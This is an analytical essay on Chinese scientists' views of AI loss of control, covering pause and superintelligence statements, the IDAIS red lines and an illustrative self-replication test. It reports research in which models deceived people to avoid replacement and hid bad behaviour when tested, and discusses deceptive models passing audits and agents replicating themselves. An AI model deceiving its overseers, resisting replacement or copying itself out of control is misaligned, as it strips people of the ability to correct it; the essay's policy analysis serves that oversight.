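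Zeng has given another argument that does not depend on bad data. In 2023 he told the UN Security Council that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", as MIRI quotes him, and that finding such reasons might take decades. In a 2024 interview he said that a superintelligence would see humans as humans see ants. The danger is indifference, since people don't hate ants but still build houses on top of them. The analogy omits an important difference, though, because ants did not design humans. Engineers have some influence over what an AI system cares about, and the dispute is about whether they can use that influence well enough.

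### Decisions, speed and agents

An AI's indifference or wrong goal would matter little if people could switch it off at any time. Zeng told the April panel that whether people might lose that ability depends first on whether they give the decision to AI, and then on whether they can "perceive whether, when, and how we should control AI". With older systems, he said, people looked at the output and decided whether and how to use it. Now AI processes information so fast that people may not identify a risk in time, and its behaviour is harder to interpret.

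A trading firm that lets a program buy and sell shares has handed over decisions, but it can see its losses and turn the program off. A doctor who signs every recommendation from a diagnostic system without being able to judge any of them still formally makes the decisions but has little real control over them. Lasting loss of control becomes much easier when people have given a system authority to act and also can't tell when they should take that authority back.

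Zeng said that the argument does not require superintelligence, and that a misunderstanding of current AI could bring catastrophe because people trust systems that process information but do not understand it. He recalled a journalist who refused to believe him when he said that AI has no emotions. His account suggests keeping important decisions in human hands, but companies and governments may not want to. A company that waits for a person to approve each step may lose business to one that does not. In May 2023 Zeng told Wenhui Daily that generative models develop fast enough to turn potential risks into real ones within weeks, and that companies were rushing into large models while few of them talked about prevention. The following month, Russell told Andrew Yao that the seemingly unconstrained competition among technology companies was the main current concern, according to Wallstreetcn.

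Huang Tiejun is frightened by AI because it "learns pretty much everything under the sun" and runs thousands of times faster than people, Logogram reports. He noted that by 2023, language models already had more general knowledge than any individual, and machines had sensors more precise than human sense organs. At a thousand times human speed, a system could do in one hour what would take a person about six months working full-time. A supervisor who checked on it every morning would have roughly a decade's work to review each time.

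Speed and breadth give a machine an advantage, but not a reason to use it against anyone. Physical processes also limit how much speed helps, since a factory takes months to build and a cell culture grows at its own pace, however quickly the planner thinks. Speed should therefore matter most in software work, which includes much of the work of improving AI. At the World AI Conference in 2025, Zheng Nanning, a scientist who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned that recursive self-improvement could lead to loss of control. *Special Edition*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, listed this among the main points of the conference.

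Huang also separates sudden risks, such as the first atomic bomb, from gradual ones that are hard to measure while they build up, such as pollution from chemical fertiliser. He puts the flood of low-quality machine-written text in the gradual group. The slow transfer of decisions that Zeng describes seems to belong there too, and it might be harder to resist than a sudden crisis because no single step looks dangerous.

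Agents speed up that transfer. A text on the development of large models from Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, which Zhang Ya-Qin founded, describes two trends in the technology. One is models turning into agents that plan tasks, write code, use tools and work on their own next version. The other is models taking in more than language, including readings from a car's sensors and data on proteins, genes and brain activity. These trends matter for control because an agent may act on a bad plan before anyone reads it, whereas a person can read a chatbot's bad answer and ignore it. A mistake in a car or a laboratory is also harder to reverse than a mistake on a screen.

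Zhang Ya-Qin and Andrew Yao both signed a statement about a different danger, the misuse of AI, at the fifth IDAIS meeting in London in April 2026. They warned that on current trends non-state actors with limited technical ability could have some state-level means of cyberattack within a year. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the Chinese account. The statement also covers biological misuse, which Yao had raised in December 2025, when Science and Technology Daily (2025) reported his warning that language models could help someone synthesise harmful DNA sequences.

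Scientists inside Chinese companies have begun to issue warnings too, though theirs are also mostly about misuse. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, told a conference in Hong Kong in 2026 that the biological and cyberattack abilities of AI models would soon reach a level where real harm was entirely possible. The Hanoi newspaper An ninh Thủ đô reported that he thought biological risks might be harder to control, because legitimate research and misuse are more difficult to tell apart. He asked every company that releases open models to take this seriously. His concern bears on control because anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, so its maker cannot recall it after discovering a fault. Tencent had released a model called Hy4 a few days earlier and said its biological ability was well below the company's own high-risk threshold. DeepSeek,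 another Chinese developer, focused on lost jobs and social disruption at a conference in November 2025, according to DIGITIMES's *As AI advances, DeepSeek calls for moral accountability*. By October 2026 its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had co-written a paper that calls the behaviour of agents "untrustworthy", according to Thorbecke. This is closer to a warning about loss of control, and it comes from someone who sells the technology. But engineers might also call an agent untrustworthy because it makes too many mistakes to work unsupervised, so the word alone does not show that Liang fears AI will escape human control.

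## The position that superintelligence must wait for proof of safety

Developers who can neither prove that a system is safe nor count on correcting it later could choose not to build it yet. Chinese scientists who take this view have mostly expressed it by signing international statements: a March 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, a one-sentence statement on extinction risk in May 2023, and an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. Zeng Yi appears to be the only scientist in China who signed all three. He has also made the fullest argument for waiting, in an interview that People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, printed in January 2026.

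### What the statements ask

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked for a public and verifiable pause that included every important developer, and for governments to impose one if companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, audited by outsiders, to ensure that systems following them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that the pause would not apply to products already on the market or to AI research in general.

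The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published two months later, called for much less. It described reducing the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority but proposed no measures. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, and their companies continued building larger models, which the statement did not rule out.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public firmly supports the project. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), in a version dated March 2026, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The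 statement's preamble defines it more strictly, as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

The demands did not grow steadily stronger, since the mildest text came after the pause letter. The letter's six-month pause would have ended by itself, and anyone who wanted to extend it would have had to argue for more time. The 2025 statement's prohibition would stay in place until someone showed that superintelligence would be safe, which puts the burden of proof on developers. The 2025 statement is narrower in scope, though. The pause would have stopped the next models that companies were planning, while the prohibition covers a kind of system that did not exist when people signed, so a company could support it and still train its next model.

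Signing any of these texts creates no legal duty and doesn't imply full agreement. One Chinese signatory of the pause letter told the South China Morning Post (*Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*) that he did not agree with everything in it and wanted a better system for coordinating the big companies. People also read the 2025 statement differently. Stuart Russell, who signed it, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Zeng told the panel on Capitol Hill in April 2026 that "we should stop superintelligence". Russell's reading resembles the rules for new medicines, which a company may develop but not sell until they pass their trials. Zeng's reading seems closer to the text, which prohibits development itself.

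### The signatories in China

The extinction statement had more than 370 signatories when it appeared. TechNode counted three Chinese experts among them: Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhan Xianyuan of Tsinghua, and Zeng. The Center for AI Safety's list also includes Zhang Jianyi, a professor at the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute, and Alvin Wang Graylin, China president of the electronics company HTC.

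The pause letter eventually gathered 31,810 signatures. The blog post *List of Signatories in the Letter* (careersettler, 2023) reproduces an early version of the list. Of the first 237 people on it, one, the materials scientist Alfonso Ngan, worked in Hong Kong, and none gave a mainland institution. Zeng and Huang Tiejun also signed, but are not among those 237. The South China Morning Post found several lesser-known signatories, including Chen Yongli, founder of the start-up Edgenesis. The institute offered translations of the letter in French, Arabic and Brazilian Portuguese but not in Chinese, which probably limited its reach in China.

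The Future of Life Institute listed Andrew Yao with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell among the leading scientific supporters of the 2025 statement. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* adds Zhang Ya-Qin. The evidence for Xue Lan is weaker. Zeng told the April panel that he, Xue and the American physicist Max Tegmark had raised the statement "all together", and Xue, who was on the panel, did not contradict him. The institute also named a Peng Zhang among the company executives who signed but did not give his company, so he is not in the table.

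| Signatory | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng Yi, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Yes | Yes | Yes | MIRI; Center for AI Safety; Pekingnology |
| Zhang Ya-Qin, Tsinghua | — | Yes | Yes | Center for AI Safety; Asia Business Daily |
| Andrew Yao, Tsinghua | — | — | Yes | Future of Life Institute |
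| Xue Lan, Tsinghua | — | — | Yes, according to Zeng | Pekingnology |
| Huang Tiejun, Peking University | Yes | — | — | Logogram |
| Zhan Xianyuan, Tsinghua | — | Yes | — | Center for AI Safety |
| Zhang Jianyi, Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute | — | Yes | — | Center for AI Safety |
| Alfonso Ngan, University of Hong Kong | Yes | — | — | careersettler |

Organisers and journalists highlight only some of the names, so a dash does not mean that the person refused to sign. The share of Chinese signatures is also hard to compare between statements, because anyone could sign the 2025 statement online and its total had reached 134,015 by 2026. Three of the four professors work at Tsinghua, which is more informative than their share of that total.

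The small number of signatures may understate support for the pause in China. Zeng's research centres, CLAI and CAIEG, surveyed 566 people online in the week after the pause letter appeared. *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023) reports that 27% supported the pause and another 6% wanted a six-month pause on all large-model research. About 31% opposed it, and 30% thought it would have no effect. People who heard about the survey from an AI ethics centre were probably more worried than most, so these figures may overstate support. Support for regulation was much broader. About 91% wanted a mandatory framework for ethics, safety and governance covering every large model used in public services, including 81% of those who worked on large models.

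### Zeng Yi's case for delay

Zeng's reasons have changed since he signed the pause letter. In May 2023 he told Wenhui Daily that a pause was necessary because companies were experimenting too early and too aggressively, without preparing for the risks. He worried about forged information, the collapse of trust, and people giving responsibility to tools that cannot bear it. He said that current models only looked intelligent, and that a six-month pause would be better than nothing but too short to think through and prevent the risks.

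Zeng discussed superintelligence in the People's Daily interview of 9 January 2026, and China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) printed excerpts in English the following month under the headline "Better slow than sorry". He described superintelligence as close to a living being, with its own consciousness and thoughts that people would struggle to understand. He saw failed alignment and loss of control as the central dangers. If a superintelligence's goals differed even slightly from human values, he said, its abilities could magnify the difference into a catastrophe.

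Zeng thinks developers can handle familiar problems, such as leaks of private data and false information, by repeatedly attacking a model, repairing it and testing it again. He does not expect today's main method of alignment, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to work on superintelligence. He also sees no way to keep such a system safe enough, so he would rather slow down a little and build solid foundations for safety than rush humanity into irreversible danger. This position is milder than the statement he signed. The interviewer, Peng Fei, also softened the statement by describing it as a call to "postpone" (*zanhuan*) superintelligence.

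The claim that small errors grow is the most important step, and it is true only of some errors. Suppose that for every possible outcome, the value the system assigns is within some small amount ε of the value people would assign. Let A be the outcome people like best and B the one the system chooses:

1. People value B at no less than the system's value for B, minus ε.
2. The system values B at least as highly as A, because it chose B.
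3. The system values A at no less than people do, minus ε.
4. So people value B at no less than A, minus 2ε.

Letting the system choose leaves people at most 2ε worse off, however powerful it is. Zeng's conclusion therefore holds only if the system's goal is nearly right in the cases developers have examined and badly wrong in others. This is a realistic worry, because a more capable system finds options that nobody examined. If told to reduce traffic deaths in a city, a weak system might retime the lights, while a powerful one might work out that preventing all travel would prevent all the deaths. Both have the same goal, which leaves out people's wish to travel, but the omission matters only once a system can pursue the goal to an extreme.

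His doubt about human feedback is well founded, though he does not explain it in the interview. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then adjust the first model to score well on that prediction. This works only if people can tell a good answer from a bad one. If they had to compare engineering plans that no engineer understands, they might choose the more persuasive one. Developers also have other signals, such as whether a program runs or a mathematical proof is valid, so some training could still work if human feedback failed. But these signals help most where there is a correct answer to check, and questions about what people value rarely have one.

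Zeng's evidence from current models is less convincing. He cites research in which language models deceived people to avoid being replaced and hid bad behaviour when they detected that they were being tested. He asks what we should expect of superintelligence if AGI behaves like this. But he also says that AGI is a tool for processing information, while superintelligence is a different kind of thing, nearly alive. The bigger that difference, the less we can learn about superintelligence from how today's models behave. His argument would lose little without the claim about life and consciousness, since a system with neither could still pursue a wrong goal.

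Peng asked why superintelligence should not follow the pattern of earlier technologies, whose harms people eventually learned to manage. Liang Zheng, deputy dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, had made that case in 2023 in the same issue of Wenhui Daily that carried Zeng's interview. He pointed out that cars had brakes before they went on general sale and that engineers were still adding airbags a century later, though he admitted that AI was moving unusually fast. Zeng replied to Peng that the earlier harms were confined to particular areas, whereas superintelligence would be a systemic risk. His argument for waiting depends on there being no chance to fix a badly designed superintelligence afterward, whereas people can fix a car's design after it has killed someone.

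Waiting also does harm, such as delaying new medicines. If a year's delay forgoes benefits worth B and lowers the probability of a catastrophe of size L by d, the delay is worthwhile when d × L is greater than B. Because extinction makes L enormous, even a tiny d seems to be enough, but the same calculation would justify a second year and a third, for as long as d stayed above zero. So it matters a great deal whether researchers can use the time to make superintelligence safer. If they need to study more capable models to learn how to control them, a strict halt might produce little knowledge.

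### Who would certify safety

The 2025 statement does not specify who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus, or what level of safety they would have to agree on. The pause letter was more specific about procedure, since it asked for outside auditors, but its safety standard was inconsistent. It called for systems to be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". A footnote to that phrase cites the OECD's AI principles, which require only that systems pose no "unreasonable safety risk". If a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe were judged reasonable, a system could meet the OECD standard without being safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

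Requiring strict proof would probably make a temporary prohibition permanent, and Zeng doubts that such proof is possible. Scientific consensus is an easier standard to meet, but a few determined doubters might block it for decades, or scientists who already think the danger is exaggerated might declare it reached immediately. Much would depend on who got a vote, and many of the people who know the most about advanced models work for the companies that want to build them. Zeng told the panel that scientists had to speak from science and not from benefit, which suggests he would exclude those companies' employees or at least discount their views.

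Zeng proposed an efficient international body with the power to act. In the People's Daily interview he mentioned the scientific panel on AI and the dialogue on AI governance that the UN General Assembly decided in August 2025 to create, but he thought such efforts had to go further. Xue Lan told the April panel that international efforts were fragmented and not effective enough. He gave three reasons: the risks are uncertain, technology moves faster than governance, and geopolitics divides the main AI countries. All three would make it harder to certify superintelligence.

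Xue's support for the statement is a little surprising given his "agile governance" approach, which relies on correcting rules later. He told the senators' panel that regulators should avoid heavy punishments except where there is clear danger to the public interest. The two positions can fit together if superintelligence is an exception because there might be no chance to correct the rules later. Xue did not make that argument on the panel.

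The condition of public support has a separate problem, because superintelligence would affect every country but the organisers measured opinion only in the United States. In their poll, 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence before scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. In the 2023 survey by Zeng's centres, 86% of respondents expected large AI models to have a positive effect on society, but the survey had no question about superintelligence. Zeng did not mention public support in the People's Daily interview.

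### Whether a prohibition could hold

On 30 March 2023, the day after the institute launched the pause letter, leading Chinese technology companies said they did not want a pause or a slowdown, according to China Daily's *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2023). Hinton had not signed the letter, and Wenhui Daily reported that in May he called the idea of stopping AI development too naive. By October 2025 he had signed the call for a prohibition, which was narrower than stopping AI development altogether.

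A single developer could defeat a prohibition on superintelligence. If ten developers could build such a system, and each had an independent 5% chance of breaking the rules, the chance that all ten complied would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Zeng seems to accept this. He said that making the first superintelligence might not need international cooperation, but making it safe for everyone would. He also said that some developed countries had their foot flat on the accelerator, and that countries with advanced technology had a greater duty to prevent reckless development. He did not say what China, which also has advanced AI, should give up.

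A country might think that holding back only hands the lead to a rival, which is a good reason to race if the winner can control what it builds. If Zeng is right that nobody knows how to control superintelligence, the winner would gain nothing, and a country that believed him would have much less reason to compete. It would still have some reason, because a rival's uncontrolled system could harm it anyway and it might trust its own engineers more than the rival's. How well a prohibition held would therefore depend partly on whether governments were persuaded of the danger and partly on whether they could check on each other. The pause letter called for governments to track large pools of computing power, which would make checking easier, though less so if developers found ways to build very capable systems with modest resources.

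The pause letter's record is not encouraging. Huang Tiejun claimed in mid-2025 that the letter was why OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5. Logogram finds this implausible because OpenAI had launched several other important models in the meantime, and there were many signs that its actual worry was that GPT-5 would disappoint people.

### Huang Tiejun's spear and shield

In the same interview, a journalist asked Huang whether pushing for both capability and safety was contradictory. He answered by comparing capability to a spear and safety to a stronger shield. Logogram remarks that a six-month pause may not dull the spear but "is certainly a break in the sharpening".

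The two views are compatible if Huang saw the pause as a chance for defence to catch up. The letter described it that way, asking laboratories to spend the six months on safety protocols. He has also called for investing as much in dealing with risks as in development, though he doubted that this was realistic. If it is not, a pause would be one of the few other ways for defence to catch up. The letter is harder to reconcile with a general rule against ever slowing capability for the sake of safety. His answer in the interview sounds like such a rule, but it was a brief reply to a journalist.

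Huang's later view conflicts more directly with the 2025 statement than with the letter he signed. Zeng agrees that defences work against ordinary harms, and his cycle of attack, repair and testing is a kind of defence. They would disagree about superintelligence, because Zeng thinks nobody has a defence against it or a proven way to build one. Huang has not said how defenders would stay ahead of a machine that he says runs thousands of times faster than people.

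### A weaker request in July 2026

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. Nolan (2026), in *AI行业一众领军人物呼吁美国政府调控AI发展节奏*, names Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Zhao Shengjia among them, but nobody who works in China. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools that would let countries control the pace of AI, in particular where AI systems design their own successors faster than people can follow. They did not ask anyone to slow down immediately.

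The signatories were asking the American government for help, so the absence of Chinese names is little evidence of whether Chinese scientists agreed. But Gao Wen and Gong Ke have publicly rejected American calls to slow down. The July request is much weaker than a prohibition, but it might matter more in practice to someone who shares Zeng's view. A ban on superintelligence would require China and the United States to verify each other's compliance, and the 2025 statement does not propose a way to do that.

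## The position that certain AI capabilities must be forbidden

Two years before the superintelligence statement, Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng Yi signed a narrower proposal that gave more detail about enforcement. It called for governments to forbid a short list of AI capabilities and behaviours and leave most other development alone. Huang Tiejun, who would rather strengthen defences than limit AI's capabilities, also supports this, as do several people who run or advise Chinese companies that build large models.

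### Red lines and the bottom line

Each forbidden item on such a list is called a red line. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that began in September 2025, distinguish limits on how people use AI from limits on what AI systems can do. For example, a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons restricts users, while a ban on systems that copy themselves without permission requires developers to make sure their systems cannot do so.

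The idea of forbidding certain AI capabilities resembles bottom-line thinking, the practice of planning from the worst case, which Xi Jinping has urged on officials for more than a decade. Officials set a minimum, and people may develop freely above it. In its farmland policy, for example, the government has held since 2006 to a "red line" of 1.8 billion mu (about 120 million hectares) of arable land, which it treats as the least the country needs for food security. Cities may keep expanding as long as the total stays above the line.

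The resemblance may not mean much. The Chinese text of the first IDAIS statement uses the ordinary word for red lines (*hongxian*), not the political term, and North American and European scientists also signed it. Chinese leaders may also mean something different by human control. Xi spoke about AI escaping control at the World AI Conference in July 2026, apparently for the first time. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the speech, one contributor pointed out that an essay in the party's top theory journal seemed to define human control more broadly, to include preserving people's judgement and power. An official and a computer scientist could both promise to keep AI under human control and still disagree about which capabilities to forbid.

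Red lines would barely restrict most developers, so they suit scientists who do not want a general halt. A ban on autonomous replication, for example, would not affect a company that makes translation software. Andrew Yao expects AI to give people a better life if governments get safety right, and Xue Lan would reserve heavy punishment for clear danger to the public, so a short list of prohibitions fits both their views. Such a list is easier to defend than a general halt in China, where the government wants AI to drive growth. The campaign's organisers also argue that red lines are the "lowest common denominator" on which rival states can agree.

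These advantages depend on the forbidden capabilities being very different from what companies want to build. Autonomous replication probably is, but self-improvement, which the same scientists would also forbid, is much closer to what companies want, because AI companies are trying to use AI to speed up their own research.

### From a principle to a list

Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell convened the first IDAIS meeting at Ditchley Park in October 2023. They published a joint statement on 31 October, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a release from Russell's research centre at Berkeley, gives the text in English and Chinese. The signatories wanted developers to register every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies and derivatives.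 They also wanted governments to monitor large data centres and require independent audits.

They recommended "clear red lines" without saying where any of them lay, but were more specific about what should follow a breach. Developers would have to shut down the system and every copy of it immediately, and governments would cooperate to make sure that this was possible. This requirement is demanding but practical for a model that runs only on its maker's servers, whereas shutting down an open-weight model would mean finding every computer to which anyone had downloaded the files.

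The second meeting supplied the list. It took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, and the signatories proposed five red lines, which they said they would add to later. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets them out as follows:

- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** A system must not be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers exact copies and also new systems of similar or greater ability.
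- **Power seeking.** A system must not "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence".
- **Weapons.** A system must not "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- **Cyberattacks.** A system must not be able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
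- **Deception.** A system must not be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely it is to cross any of the other lines, or whether it could.

Most of these lines depend on a word that someone would have to interpret, such as "unduly", "substantially", "serious" or "consistently". For example, OpenAI's agents acted without a human attacker in the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face. The line on cyberattacks would forbid this only if the losses were serious, so a regulator would first have to estimate the damage and decide how much counts as serious.

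The red line against deception protects the other four, because regulators would check those mainly by testing, and a deceptive model could pass the tests. It is also the hardest to check, because a model that successfully deceives its testers looks just like an honest one. Testers could secretly train a model to have a hidden ability and see whether auditors find it. This would usefully measure the auditors' skill, but it would not prove that another model has no hidden abilities.

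To enforce the lines, the signatories proposed registering models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, and aligning rules across countries. A country whose regulations fell short in an international audit would lose access to global markets. Developers would have to show that their systems will not cross the lines, through methods such as rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. This condition is much easier to meet than one requiring proof, so Zeng Yi, who doubts that anyone can prove an AI system completely safe, could sign without contradicting himself.

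According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the scientists presented the list on the second day to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. The organisers reported that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but this is the organisers' impression of a private meeting, and verbal approval does not commit a government to anything.

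### Institutions in Venice, deception in Shanghai

The third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, was about who would enforce such lines. Quoting the statement, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported in *AI could soon be beyond our control* that its signatories wanted national authorities to respond to AI incidents and, in time, a new international body. This body would ensure that states adopted at least "model registration, disclosure, and tripwires". Tripwires are warning signs agreed in advance that would trigger a response. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, developers would have to show their own country's authorities that they would not cross lines such as those drawn up in Beijing. The signatories also wanted governments, philanthropists and companies to fund research into ways of verifying developers' and states' safety claims.

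Futurism's *Loss of human control or malicious use of these AI systems* criticized the scientists for being clear about remedies but vague about the risks and how they might arise. This is fair to the Venice text alone, but the Beijing list had named five dangers six months earlier. Neither text explains how a system that crossed one of the lines would then cause a catastrophe, the step that people who think the danger is exaggerated are most likely to question.

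The fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, dealt with deception. By then the signatories thought the danger was no longer hypothetical. They wrote that some existing systems already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". The word "propensity" goes further than the Beijing list, where the deception line concerns only what a system is able to do. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the organisers' account of the first four meetings, lists three demands:

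- Developers of advanced models should have to test them, attack them to find weaknesses, and monitor them before and after release.
- Countries should agree on red lines that they can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards.
- Researchers should work on systems that are safe from the start of their design, so that safety is not something added later.

The emphasis on verification seems to respond to a weakness in the Beijing list, since a rule against "undue" influence does little if two governments cannot agree whether anyone has broken it. Zhou Bowen, whose laboratory was one of the hosts, took part but is not on the list of signatories published by IDAIS. Zeng Yi and Huang Tiejun are not on it either. None of them has explained why, but all three have supported red lines elsewhere, so their absence is not strong evidence of disagreement.

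### Why London turned to misuse

The statement from the fifth meeting, held at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, differs considerably from the earlier ones. It never mentions red lines, and it discusses criminals and terrorists more than AI systems that escape control. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin among the signatories.

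The signatories chose cyberattacks first because they thought the harm was about to happen. According to the text that Tsinghua University published, advanced systems could already do coding work in hours that would take expert teams weeks, and could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. Attackers might soon be able to shut down hospitals, power grids or air traffic control without the state resources they once needed. The signatories thought some damage was now likely whatever governments did, and hoped to keep it from reaching the scale of a whole society.

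The signatories put biology second because they expected the same pattern to unfold there more slowly. They wrote that in two years AI systems had gone from scoring well below experts with doctorates to outperforming them at answering open questions, writing laboratory procedures and working out why an experiment had failed. The systems could also help untrained people through some steps of laboratory work. The signatories wanted governments to limit the riskiest biological tools and data to vetted users, and to require DNA synthesis companies to screen every order for dangerous sequences.

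Their main legal proposal is that governments and developers agree on levels of cyber capability at which a model must be tested before release, and at which its developer must delay the release. A "legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone" would fix these levels. A binding rule would keep a company that delays from losing customers to its rivals, at least where the rivals' governments have also signed the compact.

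The signatories thought delay was especially important for open-weight models, because nobody can undo their release. Users can also remove such a model's safeguards with further training. The signatories therefore suggested removing the most dangerous biological material from the training data, although they did not think this would work for long by itself.

A threshold of this kind is weaker than a red line. The Beijing signatories wanted nobody to build certain systems, while the London signatories would let a developer build one and release it after fixing the problems. They feared that an AI catastrophe would squander the technology's benefits, just as the Chernobyl accident still damages the reputation of nuclear power even though modern reactors are much safer. This argument should appeal to governments that care mostly about growth.

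They also described the trouble in cybersecurity as a warning about loss of control. The connection is only partly convincing, since checking users' identities does nothing to stop a system that acts without a user. But governments that learn to test models for hacking ability, and write thresholds into law, could use the same inspectors and law for replication or deception. China and the United States may also find it easier to start with misuse, since neither gains from terrorists having better weapons.

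| Meeting | Place and hosts | Signatories at mainland Chinese institutions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Ditchley Park; CHAI, FAR AI, Ditchley Foundation | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi, Zhang Hongjiang | CHAI |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Aman Summer Palace hotel | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Huang Tiejun, Zhang Hongjiang, Wang Zhongyuan, Yang Yaodong, Zhang Peng, Li Hang, Tian Tian, Tian Suning | *International Dialogues on AI Safety* |
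| Venice, September 2024 | Casa dei Tre Oci; Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Zhang Hongjiang, Wang Zhongyuan, Yang Yaodong, Tang Jie, He Tianxing, Lu Chaochao, Yang Chao | *International Dialogues on AI Safety* |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Tian Tian, He Tianxing, Lu Chaochao, Fu Jie, Xu Wei, Zhu Yibo, Wei Kai, Hu Naying, Gao Qiqi, Pan Xudong, Brian Tse | IDAIS |
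| London, April 2026 | Royal Society; Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | At least Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin | Tsinghua IIIS |

The signatories include people who would have to obey the red lines. Zhang Peng runs Zhipu AI and Tang Jie is its chief scientist, Li Hang was head of research at ByteDance, and Zhu Yibo is a co-founder of StepFun. Wei Kai and Hu Naying, who signed in Shanghai, work for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the state body whose president addressed the premier in January 2026.

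### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Two non-profit organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, took the idea from these small meetings to the United Nations by launching the Global Call during the General Assembly in September 2025. The Global Call asks governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them operational, with strong enforcement. By July 2026, more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations had signed it.

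Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan are among the most prominent Chinese signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Zeng wrote that red lines need "unity of knowing and acting", a phrase from Wang Yangming, the philosopher he also quoted on Capitol Hill. The call's longer list, *Individual Signatories*, adds Huang Tiejun, Tang Jie, Zhan Xianyuan, Liang Zheng and Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI. Chinese organisations that signed include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Beijing-AISI, the Shanghai AI Research Institute and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI.

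Liang Zheng is perhaps the most telling example. In 2023 he argued that people could learn to manage AI as they had learned to manage cars. That view is compatible with forbidding a few things, but it seems harder to reconcile with a prohibition on superintelligence.

The organisers could attract such different people partly because they left it to scientists and diplomats to define the red lines. They give examples, including mass surveillance, lethal autonomous weapons and self-replication, but do not ask signatories to endorse any of them, so a Chinese signatory who cares about self-replication need not take a position on surveillance. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence of how many people would support a particular red line.

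The timetable looks unrealistic even on the organisers' own account. They suggest that by the end of 2026 the General Assembly could begin work on a resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states could announce treaty negotiations. Either step would only start the process that the call wants governments to have finished by then. The progress the organisers listed in 2026 consisted of workshops and contact with diplomats from more than 20 countries.

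The organisers cite arms control treaties as evidence that such agreements are possible. One is the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which inspectors oversaw the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stocks. Another is the Biological Weapons Convention, a less encouraging precedent because it has no inspectors and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it. A trained model is much easier to hide than a chemical stockpile because its files would fit on a portable drive. But training one of the largest models takes a conspicuous data centre, so inspectors would be more likely to find the training than the finished model.

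### An illustration: the line on replication

To work as a rule, a red line needs a test, a threshold, a verifier and a consequence. The example rule below, which no government has adopted, covers autonomous replication because that red line is easier to define than most of the others.

For the test, an inspector sets up the model as an agent on a sealed network, with access to its own files, simulated money and several computers it could rent. The inspector tells the model to keep itself running elsewhere. The model succeeds if a working copy is still running on another computer a day later, without human help.

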